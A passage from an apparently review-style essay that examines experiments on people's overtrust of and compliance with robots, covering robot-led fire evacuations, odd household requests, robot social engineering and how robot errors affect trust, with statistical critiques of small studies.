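Knowing that they were in a simulation could have made people follow the robot less if fear makes people depend on a robot, as *The Development of Overtrust* suggests, or more if they follow mainly because nothing bad can happen to them. The validation study found little difference between the environments in a mild emergency, which makes it less likely that the headset alone explains a gap of 41 points.

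Visible danger is the most likely explanation, because following also fell in the dark-room condition at Georgia Tech, where only two of six people went in. The virtual fires and shootings resemble that condition more than the main study, and the results are compatible. If 59% of people in general would follow, a group of six would include two or fewer followers about one time in five. The virtual reality study was much larger, and more than half of its participants kept following, which counts against concluding from the dark room that most people stop obeying a robot once they can see that it is wrong.

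## Robots that ask people to damage property or invade privacy

Haste or fear might explain why so many people follow a guide robot in a fire. Some experiments remove both by having a robot make an odd request in a quiet room, where the person can decline. The requests have no evident purpose and involve damaging property, wasting something or invading somebody's privacy. In the best-known of these experiments, about two-thirds of participants poured orange juice into a plant when a robot asked them to, and compliance was similar whether or not the robot had just made mistakes in front of them.

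### A robot in the room and a robot on a screen

In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, an early study at Yale University, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008) tested whether people treat a robot differently when it is physically present. Participants moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on video. Separate tasks dealt with greeting, cooperation, trust and personal space. In the trust task, the robot asked participants to put books in the rubbish.

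People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it whether it was in the room or on a screen. But they were more likely to throw the books away when it was in the room, and they also kept a greater distance from it. If people had taken the robot on the screen less seriously, they should also have been less willing to greet it or help it with ordinary tasks. The robot's presence therefore seems to matter most when a request is hard to justify, perhaps because it is awkward to refuse someone standing in front of you. The ordinary tasks may also have been so easy that people would have agreed to them in either condition.

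Misunderstanding could also explain this result. It can be hard to tell from a flat picture what a robot is gesturing at, and people who aren't sure it is gesturing at the bin will probably leave the books alone. The researchers checked this by adding three-dimensional information to the video to make the gesture clear. People were still less likely to carry out the request than when the robot was present.

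Later evidence on presence is mixed. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive when physically present than when shown on a screen, but it compared the direction of the effects, not their size. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* describes two studies in which participants searched for targets on a display and received ambiguous feedback. When they asked to stop, a coach repeatedly urged them to keep practising. In the first study, the coach was a person, a small humanoid robot called Nao or a modified Roomba, either in the room or on live video. People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a human, and the coach's physical presence had only a weak effect.

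Carrying on with a dull task is a much smaller favour than throwing away someone's books, so these results don't contradict the Yale experiment. But they make it risky to assume that a robot's physical presence always has a strong effect.

The robot's physical presence may also help explain why people followed a faulty robot in the Georgia Tech fire experiment but not in the earlier on-screen simulations. The real robot was standing in the corridor, and the Yale result suggests that this could have made people more compliant even without any feeling of danger.

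### An absent friend's letters, plant and laptop

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) studied odd requests from a robot that made mistakes. They ran the experiment in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, which looks like an ordinary home. The 40 participants, 22 women and 18 men aged 19 to 60, came one at a time. Each pretended to be visiting a friend to prepare and eat lunch. The friend was still out, so the friend's robotic assistant received the visitor.

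The robot first showed how competent it was. In the correct mode, it did what the participant selected and moved smoothly to where it was going. In the faulty mode, it carried out a selection wrongly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then made the same four requests in both modes:

1. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters from the dining table.
2. It asked them to pour orange juice into a plant.
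3. It invited them to pick up the friend's laptop from the coffee table and look up a recipe.
4. It gave them the password they needed to log in to the friend's account.

Participants noticed the faults and rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but the faults did not substantially change whether they did as it asked. Most participants complied whether or not the robot was faulty, although their willingness depended significantly on the kind of request. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of 27 out of 40 people who poured the orange juice, so 13 did not.

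With 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the faults. If 20 people met each version of the robot, and 14 poured the juice for the correct one and 13 for the faulty one, the difference would be 5 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval would run from 34 points higher compliance with the correct robot to 24 points higher compliance with the faulty one. An experiment of this size would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the faults reduced compliance by about 40 points. The result therefore makes it unlikely that seeing a robot make mistakes stops people from obeying it altogether, but it might stop a quarter of them.

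In a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), the same group sorted participants' written explanations into three categories. An answer could belong to more than one.

| Category | Participants | Example of what someone wrote |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot": just following instructions | 26 (65%) | "I felt that I had to follow the robot's instructions" |
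| The experiment: would not normally do this, or did it because it was a study | 8 (20%) | "I did it because I was taking part in an experiment" |
| Regret | 6 (15%) | "I feel really bad. I should not have done it" |

Not everyone in the "autopilot" category complied without thinking, although Salem and colleagues write that most participants followed the robot blindly. The category includes someone who thought the request odd but carried it out without questioning it, and the person in the table who felt obliged to obey. A prompt to stop and think would help someone who never considers whether a request makes sense, but it would do little for someone who has already thought about it and feels unable to refuse.

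Being in a study probably influenced more participants than the 20% who mentioned the experiment, as the researchers acknowledge, since nobody asked about it directly. Some people said in interviews that they were so absorbed by the novelty of the situation that they would have done anything the robot asked. Others thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. One participant expected robots in general, not just this one, "to always give me the right answer and the right thing".

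Salem and colleagues use cooperation with the requests as an objective measure of trust. A reviewer of their first paper objected that trust requires people to see some risk or have something at stake. The objection is strong because, by Wagner's definition, the risk must be the trusting person's own, and here the letters, plant and laptop belonged to the friend, who did not exist. At worst, participants risked some embarrassment. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana and colleagues (2024) note that researchers frequently treat compliance as a behavioural measure of trust, and give the example of a traveller who provides a thumbprint for an airport scanner. The traveller has complied, but may have thought only about catching the plane. The Hertfordshire experiment is best described as measuring compliance.

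The type of fault also matters. The robot drove badly and misread a selection, which is evidence of problems with its motors and controls. Someone deciding whether to throw away the letters has to judge whether the robot has correct information about what its owner wants, and a clumsy robot could still pass on a message correctly. If people reason this way, mistakes should reduce compliance more when they resemble the task at hand.

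In a pilot study, *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Haider, Chebotarev and colleagues (2019) had participants watch a robot fail at a task that was either related or unrelated to a later one. The robot then gave them instructions in the later task, under time pressure. The researchers expected people to trust the robot more, in both their behaviour and their answers, if its failure had been unrelated. The results leaned that way, but the study had only nine participants, in groups of four and five, so one person's decision changes the share of a group that followed the robot's instructions by 20 or 25 percentage points. Haider and colleagues say that the results confirm the hypothesis only "timidly" and that the design had flaws. The idea is plausible, but the pilot provides almost no independent evidence for it.

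### Whether it matters that an action can be undone

Salem and colleagues suggest that people's willingness depends on whether the effects of a request are revocable, meaning that someone can undo them afterwards. This fits the orange juice, which nobody can get back out of the soil. But the four requests differ in other ways too:

| Request | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm to the friend | Is there an innocent reason for it? |
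|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away the letters | Yes, until someone empties the bin | Lost post | They could be junk mail |
| Pour juice into the plant | No | A damaged plant | Hard to think of one |
| Pick up the laptop | Yes | Use of a private possession | To find a recipe for lunch |
| Log in with the password | Only partly: the visitor can log out but still knows the password | Loss of privacy | The recipe is online |

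The juice request is the worst in almost every respect. It does permanent damage and has no obvious purpose, so we cannot tell which of these made people reluctant to pour it. The password request is a better test because a loss of privacy is also permanent. If people cared only about whether they could undo an action, they should have hesitated over the password too. They may not have, because the robot had already given a reason for using the laptop. A visitor would also naturally assume that the friend had told the robot the password, which would make the robot seem authorised to share it.

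The order of the requests is another complication, since the letters came first and the password last. Washburn and colleagues point to the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. In the experiment they cite, researchers asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Twice as many agreed if they had answered a short telephone survey three days earlier. A person who has already thrown away a friend's post and picked up the laptop may find it easier to log in.

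Two of these influences affect different parts of the rule for reasonable following. Whether someone can undo an action affects the loss if the robot is wrong, and whether they can imagine a reason for the request affects their estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the friend wants to keep the letters, and that having to retrieve them from the bin is a loss of 1 unit. Throwing them away then carries a risk of 0.10 × 1 = 0.1. If leaving them on the table would annoy the friend by 0.5 units whenever the request was genuine, refusing carries a risk of 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45, so complying is sensible. For the juice, the chance that the robot is wrong might be 90% and the loss 10 units, so complying would carry a risk of 0.90 × 10 = 9, while refusing would carry a risk of only 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05.

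By these numbers, pouring the juice is clearly overtrust but throwing away the letters is not, so the four requests should not be counted as equally good evidence of overtrust. Even so, a cautious visitor could have left everything alone and asked the friend, who was due back for lunch.

To find out which influence matters more, researchers would have to vary one at a time. A robot could ask people to tear up an old newspaper, which is permanent but harmless, or to put a friend's phone in the fridge, which is pointless but easy to undo. Two small studies come close to this kind of comparison, though neither was designed to make it.

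Kannan, Yu and colleagues, a team of four students at Carnegie Mellon University, partially replicated the Hertfordshire experiment in *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* Participants asked a robot called Fetch to bring them soap, a water bottle and an apple, and then asked it where each item belonged. A hidden operator controlled the robot's answers. One group got a correct robot, another got a faulty one, and the third got one that was wrong about the first two items but right about the last. The faulty robot gave absurd directions, such as putting the soap in the fridge. People complied with it about as often as with the correct robot, and trust ratings did not differ significantly across the three groups. But the reported averages, such as 1.33 and 2.67, suggest only about three people per group, and the students could not arrange any truly irrevocable request.

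Participants commonly hesitated to put a full container of dish soap in the rubbish, and those with a faultier robot often looked to the people running the study for confirmation. Soap makes no more sense in a fridge than in a bin, so this hesitation suggests that people also care about waste or permanence, not only about whether they can think of a reason for the request. Anyone could have taken the soap back out of the bin, just like the letters, so whether people regard an action as irrevocable evidently depends on more than whether they could physically reverse it.

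Washburn and colleagues made the second comparison in a university library in Nevada, where they recruited students to follow a package delivery robot and put down a package at each of three stops. The second stop was outside a common room that had no sign but looked private. One participant said it "could have been off limits." Participants could leave the package on a table inside the room or on the corridor floor.

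When the packages had no labels, two of the 11 people who were alone went in. When the packages carried the name of a person whose office was off that room, five of seven did, and some walked into the office and handed the package over. If labels made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The label gave people a reason to be there. Reversibility does not explain the difference, because a misplaced package is equally easy to retrieve with or without a label. All seven pairs of friends went in, whether or not there was a label, so company may have made the intrusion feel less serious.

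A reason can persuade people to comply without being a good one. Salem and colleagues worry that a malfunctioning home robot could remind someone with dementia to take the same dose of medicine several times. A request to pour orange juice into a plant pot at least alerts people that something is wrong, but each of these reminders would sound normal, so a dangerous fault could go unnoticed.

*Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people turned down free gifts from robots because they inferred bad intentions when an offer had no obvious purpose. In the Robot House, by contrast, participants knew whose robot it was and why it was there, and they went along with most of its odd requests.

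### Requests that people ignored

The last stop in the library was an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound. Depending on the trial, the robot turned back as soon as the participant delivered the package, waited at the door for a minute, or nudged the door. Nobody opened it. One participant remarked that a delivery driver wouldn't open somebody's door either. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought the robot was malfunctioning, and one of them ran back to report it.

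Washburn and colleagues conclude that people did not overtrust the robot. However, the robot made only a sound when it arrived, and some participants who waited with it did not know what it was trying to do. In a separate test at another door, people understood that the robot was trying to get through only when it said "please open the door for me". People in the main experiment may therefore not have realised that the robot was asking them for anything. In the Robot House experiment, by contrast, the robot told people what to do.

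The robot in the free-gift study, a Nao, also spoke clearly, but people defied it. Twenty-one people took cookies without permission and nine touched the robot, eight of them repeatedly pressing its power button. It told them not to touch it, or not to take a cookie without its permission. Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters had to intervene. Nobody touched or stole from the human who made the same kind of offer.

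These requests were reasonable and far easier to justify than pouring juice into a plant. The researchers recorded only these people's behaviour and apparent gender, so they seem to have been passers-by rather than enrolled participants. Someone who has agreed to take part in a study has a reason to cooperate that a passer-by lacks. Robohub's *In automation we trust* reports that people at Harvard who were alone also let a robot into their dormitory in only 19% of trials. Evidently, a robot's voice and body do not guarantee that people will follow even a simple instruction.

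### Private information and money

Robots can also ask people to reveal private information or risk their money. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had iCub, a child-sized humanoid, use a con artist's methods on participants. Security researchers use the term "social engineering" for manipulating people into giving away information or access. The robot first asked participants a series of private questions of the kind a con artist would ask. It then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt and, after they had won some money, encouraged them to gamble it.

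People disclosed sensitive information, followed the robot's suggestions and gambled. Unlike the visitors in the Robot House, they had something of their own to lose, so the experiment comes closer to testing trust. But the robot had given good clues and made no mistakes, so people who took its advice on the bet were not ignoring evidence that it was incompetent. They may have generalised too far, by assuming that a robot that could help them find hidden objects could also judge a gamble. Attributing the gambling to trust would also require knowing how many people would have gambled without encouragement, since some enjoy it, particularly with money they have just won.

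Postnikoff (2020), in *Robot Social Engineering*, argues that attacks of this kind are already possible and that several published experiments in effect demonstrate them. Someone who took control of a home robot could use its social skills as well as its cameras and microphones. Experience of a robot's mistakes would give people little protection, because the attacker would want the robot to work well, as iCub did in the treasure hunt, until it asked for something harmful.

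People sometimes comply with a robot's request even when they recognise that it is wrong. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, describes an experiment called "Wicked Professor", in which a very humanlike robot used its authority to press people into socially inappropriate acts. Most participants realised that the requests were morally wrong, but they eventually gave in and held the robot morally responsible. They complied without believing that the robot was right, so correcting their beliefs about its judgement might not have changed what they did.

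## Whether seeing a robot make mistakes stops people following it

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a robot's mistakes matter. In the mock fire at Georgia Tech, all 13 people whose robot had earlier taken them on a detour still followed it, and at the University of Hertfordshire people carried out odd requests about as readily for a faulty robot as for a competent one. In online experiments, one bad performance can reduce the number of people who follow a robot by half or more. In the Georgia Tech group's 2015 study of apologies, 71% of people followed a robot that had guided them well, but only 24% followed one that had guided them badly and not apologized.

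### A second maze after a bad guide

Robinette and colleagues also tested the effect of a single failure in their online experiments, in which people chose before each of two mazes whether to use a guide robot. An efficient robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, a circuitous robot tried many routes and took about 90 seconds, and an incorrect robot went straight to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped. Recruitment continued until 30 people had used each kind of robot in the first maze. The robot then behaved the same way in the second maze, although participants did not know that it would.

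In the first version, 106 people could earn a bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. About 85% of them took the robot into the first maze, knowing almost nothing about it. Among the 60 whose robot did badly, self-reported trust fell by 53%, and only 24 said they had trusted the robot when deciding whether to use it in the second maze. Yet 42 of the 60 (70%) took it again, compared with 25 of the 30 people (83%) whose robot was efficient. With groups this small, the 13-point gap could easily be due to chance.

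In the second version, 129 people had 60 seconds to get out of a building and "survive". About 70% used the robot at the start, a smaller share than in the first version, and many of those who refused did not want to trust a machine with their lives. People were now much less likely to use the robot again after a bad first maze (31 of 60, or 52%) than after a good one (29 of 30, or 97%).

The same failures reduced use of the robot by 13 points when a dollar was at stake and by 45 points when the participant's simulated life was. The stakes may not explain the whole gap, because the emergency robot also had arms and a sign, and the instructions described a building instead of a maze. But if higher stakes do make people more likely to stop using a robot after it makes mistakes, the behavior in the Georgia Tech fire is harder to explain, since a smoky corridor should have felt more dangerous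 than a countdown on a screen.

The type of failure made almost no difference. With the bonus, 21 of 30 people went back to the circuitous robot and 21 of 30 to the incorrect one. In the emergency, the figures were 15 and 16. This is not very surprising, because the emergency ended after 60 seconds and the circuitous robot needed 90, so anyone who relied on either robot all the way "died".

People also have to notice a failure before it can change their behaviour. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that circled an obstacle and another that searched everywhere except where the exit was. They dropped both because participants took so long to realise that anything was wrong. Some followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. Even in the final experiments, six people who returned to a bad robot for the bonus and two who returned to one in the emergency had not realised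 that it had performed poorly.

In the emergency version, 13 of the 31 participants who went back to the robot mentioned curiosity in their comments, eight thought it did better than they would alone, and six expected it to improve. Of the 29 who refused, 25 cited its poor performance. One person who refused reported trusting the robot, but explained that they trusted it not to find the exit.

Apart from curiosity, people commonly follow the robot because of how good they think it is or how good they think the alternative is. A sensible person could make either judgement after seeing the robot fail once.

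### How much one failure should change someone's mind

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when it is reasonable to go back to following a robot after it fails. Suppose that people start with a belief about the robot, called a prior, as if they had already seen it try a number of times. They estimate its chance of success by dividing the successes by the attempts. A strong prior might be like having seen nine successes and one failure, and a weak prior like having seen two successes and one failure. A person with each prior then watches the robot fail.

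| | Chance of success before | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior (9 successes, 1 failure) | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Weak prior (2 successes, 1 failure) | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

Both people use the same rule to learn from the failure, but the person with the strong prior hardly changes their estimate. Whether either should keep following the robot depends on their chances without it. Before the emergency mazes, Robinette and colleagues told participants that people with a good guide typically survived, people with a bad guide typically did not, and about half of those without a robot survived. Given that information, following the robot is the better choice whenever its chance of guiding well is above 0.50.

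After one failure, the person with the strong prior is still far above that threshold and would reach it only after eight failures. The person with the weak prior is exactly at the threshold and could reasonably choose either way. If all 60 participants had been in that position, a split of 31 to 29 would be roughly the expected result. The real group was no doubt more varied, but the split could have occurred without anyone ignoring the failure they saw.

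Under the rule for reasonable following, a person can therefore follow the robot again as long as its chance of success, lowered to account for the failure, is still higher than that of their other options. If a clearly marked exit has a 95% chance of being safe, even the person with the strong prior should use it instead. They should also have used it before the robot failed, when they estimated the robot's chance of success at 90%, so choosing the robot over the exit would not be a mistake in how they responded to the failure.

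Counting attempts this way also assumes that each one is independent of the others. A robot that slipped on a wet floor may do better next time, but one with the wrong map will go to the wrong place again. The maze robots were like the one with the wrong map, because the researchers had programmed them to repeat their performance. Someone who suspected a lasting fault would have been right to give one failure much more weight than it has in the table.

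The prior itself may also be unjustified, since nobody in these experiments had seen an unfamiliar robot succeed nine times. A person who starts at 0.90 because machines usually work, and correctly revises the estimate to 0.82, may still rely on the robot far more than is warranted. So when a mistake changes participants' behaviour little, they may have disregarded the evidence, or they may have weighed it properly against a belief that was too favourable from the start. It is not possible to tell which from following rates alone.

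### How serious the mistake was and when it came

People consider some robot errors more serious than others, although the calculation gives every failure the same weight. In *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate 20 possible errors by a household robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting a phone in the toaster to charge it averaged 6.2, and telling a visitor the owner's private information averaged 6.1. Changing the channel during a favourite programme averaged 3.0, and leaving a drink on the wrong side of the table averaged 2.6.

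In *A matter of consequences*, the same group (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues) then used an online storyboard to test whether big errors damage trust more than small ones. Participants imagined living with a humanoid called Jace and watched it carry out ten tasks. One group saw no errors. In the other four groups, Jace got the first three and the last three tasks wrong and the four in between right. Depending on the group, the errors were big in both sets, small in both sets, big then small, or small then big. A fire then broke out in the kitchen in the story, and participants chose whether to leave it to Jace, deal with it themselves, fight it together with Jace, or get out with Jace and call the fire brigade.

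Among the 154 people who passed the attention checks, those who had seen Jace complete ten tasks without error were especially likely to say they would leave the fire to it. Those who had seen big errors at the start and end of the tasks were especially likely to say that they didn't trust Jace and would deal with the fire themselves. People who had seen small errors tended to say they would fight the fire together with Jace.

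These errors had little in common with firefighting, so the result seems to count against the idea that mistakes matter only when they resemble the later task. But some participants blamed Jace for the fire, with comments such as "he set the kitchen on fire". This was plausible, since Jace had put a phone in a toaster. For these participants, the earlier errors were directly relevant to whether the robot should be in the kitchen.

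Participants said what they would do in a storyboard story, and one of the four answers, leaving and calling the fire brigade, is hard to interpret because it is sensible in any house fire, however reliable the robot is. A person who chose it may still have trusted Jace a great deal with everything else.

To study the timing of a robot's mistakes, Rossi and colleagues had six people visit the Robot House at the University of Hertfordshire twice a week for three weeks. The robot, a Care-O-bot 4, made serious mistakes, such as revealing a participant's secret to a visitor and apparently leaving the gas on. Three people saw these mistakes on the first day and three on the last. On the final visit, an alarm sounded and the robot announced a fire in the garage.

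Of the three people who had seen late errors, two would leave the fire to the robot and one would help it. None of the three who had seen early errors would rely on it at all. Rossi and colleagues conclude that errors damage trust most at the beginning, when people are forming their opinion of a robot. In their 2018 paper, they had predicted that a big error would do more damage at the end, because there would be no time to recover from it.

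Six people are too few to show whether the timing of the errors mattered. If it made no difference, and three of the six were going to rely on the robot anyway, those three would all fall in the same group by chance one time in ten. Two of the three people who saw early errors chose the option that involved calling the fire brigade, so their choice is weak evidence of distrust. When the robot asked whether it had made any errors, participants said it had not, but they later rated the same errors as serious. The researchers suspect that people were reluctant to criticise the robot in its presence, which is a reason for caution about any study in which a robot collects opinions about itself.

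### Which failures cost confidence, and how quickly it returns

Researchers can use bets to measure what people expect of a robot without asking them about trust. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos online of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants staked $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in choosing the coin) to +5 (very confident in choosing the robot). Because the coin always had a 50% chance of winning, people's choices depended mainly on what they thought of the robot. In an evacuation, people may also be unsure how good the alternative to following the robot is.

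| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without managing to grip it | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

Visible physical trouble seems to have lowered people's opinion of the robot most, and smooth movement with the wrong object least. One participant who had seen it bin the stapler still believed in its abilities but doubted it would pick the right item. But the evidence that the type of failure matters is weak. After correction for the number of tests, the probability of such differences arising by chance was 0.068, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The result for the thermos is also misleading, because 42% of the people who saw that video thought the robot had done its job and so were not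 reacting to a failure.

Face-to-face experiments also found no clear effect of the type of error. In *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, Flook, Shrinah and colleagues had 100 people assemble a large toy car under a robot's guidance. The robot either worked properly, knocked parts off the table, or gave a wrong instruction that made the last step impossible. People who saw either error rated their trust somewhat lower, but they were no less willing to work with the robot again in a factory, an office or a home, or to let it care for a relative. In a separate experiment with 60 people, participants walked closer to a robot after it had made a mistake, the opposite of what one would expect if they trusted it less.

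Flook and colleagues point out that these errors caused annoyance at most, and that most people enjoyed the novelty of meeting a robot. Their result resembles that of the bonus version of the maze, where people also reported less trust after a failure but mostly kept using the robot. When little is at stake, mistakes seem to change what people say about a robot more easily than what they are willing to do with it.

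The betting study found a much clearer effect of later success. Some participants saw the robot fail and then complete the task in the same video. Their confidence rose, and the researchers could not distinguish the change from that of people who had seen no failure. Everyone then watched two more successful attempts, after which 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored slightly lower on average, at 3.88 compared with 4.58 for the others.

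The counting rule predicts roughly this kind of recovery. With the weak prior, a person's confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.50 after one failure, and two successes bring it back to 4/6, or 0.67. But Violette and colleagues found that people ended up more confident than they had been before the first video, perhaps because they began with even weaker opinions or gave extra weight to what they had seen most recently.

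This suggests another reason why the detour at Georgia Tech had so little effect. The robot eventually reached the conference room, so participants saw it fail and then succeed, and the delay did them no harm. The circuitous robot in the emergency maze also found the exit eventually, but too late to save anyone. If people judge a robot by whether it got them what they needed, they would see the maze detour as a much clearer failure than the one at Georgia Tech.

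### An attentive robot that is often wrong

A robot's manner can also offset its mistakes. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robot dog searching an outdoor area for ten cubes, half of which carried symbols needed for deciphering a code. A hidden operator made the dog either competent, finding useful cubes, or error-prone, finding only one. The operator also varied how attentive the dog was. An attentive dog stayed close during the student's turn, danced when the student found a useful cube and lowered its head when the cube was useless. An inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

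The students then solved nine visual puzzles, each with four possible answers. Before the student chose, the dog walked to the answer it recommended. It was right about the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong about five of the harder ones. The researchers counted how often students gave the same wrong answer as the dog.

Students who had worked with an error-prone but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as students whose dog had been competent. Students whose dog had been error-prone and inattentive did so less often. The trust questionnaire showed the same pattern more strongly. In interviews, 68% of the students with the attentive, error-prone dog expressed high trust, compared with 30% of those with the inattentive, error-prone one. One student said of the attentive dog, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time." A student with the inattentive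 one said, "Once it got it wrong, I lost all confidence in it."

The behavioural evidence is only just statistically significant, with about 20 students in each group. The dog also began to make mistakes just as the puzzles became hard. A student guessing at random would have matched its wrong answer a quarter of the time, so not every match shows that the student was following the dog. Guessing cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, though, because all the groups faced the same puzzles.

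The students with the attentive dog did notice its errors. They generally rated the error-prone dogs as less competent, and the researchers had warned everyone that the dog was still in training. Some students seem to have taken the errors as a sign that the dog was trying, like a well-meaning partner. The virtual reality study at UC Merced had found only a correlation between liking a robot and following it into danger. Manor and colleagues randomly assigned students to a friendly or an unfriendly version, while balancing the groups by gender and attitude to robots, so the difference in manner probably caused the difference in following.

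### Why the physical and online results differ

An online experiment closely resembled the Georgia Tech fire experiment. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) had 480 people follow a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot took a direct route for half of them and first drove in a figure of eight around an office for the other half. In pilot tests, 64% of people rated the robot that took the detour as a bad guide. After this walk, an emergency began with a 40-second countdown.

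In some groups, a single robot waited at the door and led the way to an out-of-sight exit on the right. In others, stationary robots pointed from one junction to the next. Half of the participants also saw a simulated crowd run to the left. Participants chose whether to use the robot by moving, with it in front of them, rather than deciding in advance as in the mazes.

The table compares the results for a single leading robot with those from the mazes and the physical fire.

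| Experiment | Followed or chose a robot that had guided well | Followed or chose a robot that had guided badly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical fire, Georgia Tech | 100% (13 of 13) | 100% (13 of 13) | 0 points |
| Online maze, money bonus | 83% (25 of 30) | 70% (42 of 60) | 13 points |
| Online maze, simulated survival | 97% (29 of 30) | 52% (31 of 60) | 45 points |
| Online office, no crowd | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
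| Online office, crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% | 33 points |

People do seem to follow a physical robot more readily than one on a screen. Without a crowd, 75% of people followed a faultless robot on the screen, while all 13 people at Georgia Tech and about 95% at Penn State followed working robots in real buildings. But this does not mean that a physical robot's mistakes have less effect. Only 13 people in the physical fire experiment had seen the detour, so a drop of up to about 25 points could have gone undetected. The drop in the online office without a crowd was only 15 points, so on this comparison the two experiments do not conflict over the effect of the detour.

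The Hertfordshire experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, and in the experiment with the dog, a physical robot's mistakes clearly reduced trust when it was inattentive. It is therefore too early to conclude that people disregard the mistakes of a robot in the room with them. The larger drops of 45 and 33 points still need an explanation, because a drop of that size would probably have appeared in the Georgia Tech fire experiment.

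Part of the explanation may be how relevant the earlier mistake was to the later choice. It was highly relevant in the mazes, where the robot had just failed at the task it was about to repeat, but less so at Hertfordshire, because bad driving has no bearing on what the robot's owner wants. This accounts for some of the contrast between the mazes and the odd requests, but not for the contrast between the physical fire and the online offices, because in both the robot took a needless detour to a meeting room and then offered to lead the way out. Errors can also affect trust in quite different tasks, as Jace's household blunders and the dog's failed searches did.

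When people decide may also matter. In the mazes, they answered an on-screen question before the robot appeared, when they could consider its record and refuse without having to turn away from a robot in front of them. At Georgia Tech, the robot was already waving its arms in the corridor. In the pilot tests, some participants followed a lost robot for a quarter of an hour, which suggests that people who have started to follow do not keep reconsidering whether they should.

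But 70% of those playing for a bonus took the bad robot back even though they decided in advance, and the result with the crowd shows that people were not always lenient when the robot was in front of them. None of these experiments varied only the moment of choice. Researchers could do so fairly easily by asking half the participants, after the alarm but before they open the door, whether they want the robot to guide them.

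There is more direct evidence for the role of a clear alternative, because Nayyar and Wagner varied whether people had one within a single experiment. When there was no crowd, participants could not see an exit in either direction, and the robot was their only source of directions even if it had a poor record. The detour reduced the share who followed it by 15 points. When a crowd was running the other way, participants had someone else to follow, and the same detour reduced the share by 33 points, to about a quarter of the share that followed a faultless robot. A difference this large between the two drops would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the evidence is only suggestive.

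The stationary robots attracted fewer people in every condition. Without a crowd, 27% of participants followed them after good guidance and 19% after bad guidance. With a crowd, only 2% followed after good guidance and 3% after bad. A robot's mistakes have the most effect on people who are undecided about following it. Mistakes can't deter many people when almost nobody would follow the robot anyway, and they may not deter people when nearly everybody feels compelled to follow it.

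This fits the other results reasonably well. In the emergency mazes, participants knew that about half of people survived without a robot, so going alone was a real option, and a failure by the robot was enough to lead many of them to choose it. At Georgia Tech, smoke made not following the robot unattractive and there was no crowd to follow, so people could have thought noticeably less of the robot after its detour and still preferred to follow it.

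## What people believe about the robot, and what stress and human likeness add

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people follow a robot that has given them reason to doubt it. People may overestimate what it knows, defer to machine advice regardless of its quality, or treat the robot as an authority. Stress may impair their judgement, or they may respond to a humanlike machine as they would to a person. These explanations can all be true at once, and researchers have designed few experiments to distinguish them. But they lead to different predictions, some of which have turned out to be wrong.

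### Crediting the robot with knowledge it lacks

When Georgia Tech announced the results of its fire experiment, Wagner said that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they really do and never go wrong. Someone who believes this has to explain a robot's apparent mistake in another way, perhaps by supposing that the robot had a reason for its detour or that they had misunderstood what it was doing. The mistake then barely lowers their opinion of the robot, because they do not blame the robot for it.

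Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, asked people to explain a disagreement between a robot and a human. Online, 176 participants watched a video filmed from the point of view of someone using a family healthcare robot. The robot announced that it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembered it as being due at 5 p.m. Participants imagined they were the user, chose when to take the medicine, and then gave what they thought was the most likely reason for the discrepancy.

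Of the participants, 113 (64%) chose the robot's time and 53 (30%) chose the time the user remembered. The last row of the table was calculated by subtraction.

| Most likely reason for the discrepancy | Participants who gave it | How many of them chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake, such as misremembering | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The clocks or the time zone had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |
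| The robot had malfunctioned or had the wrong settings | 35 | 16 (46%) |
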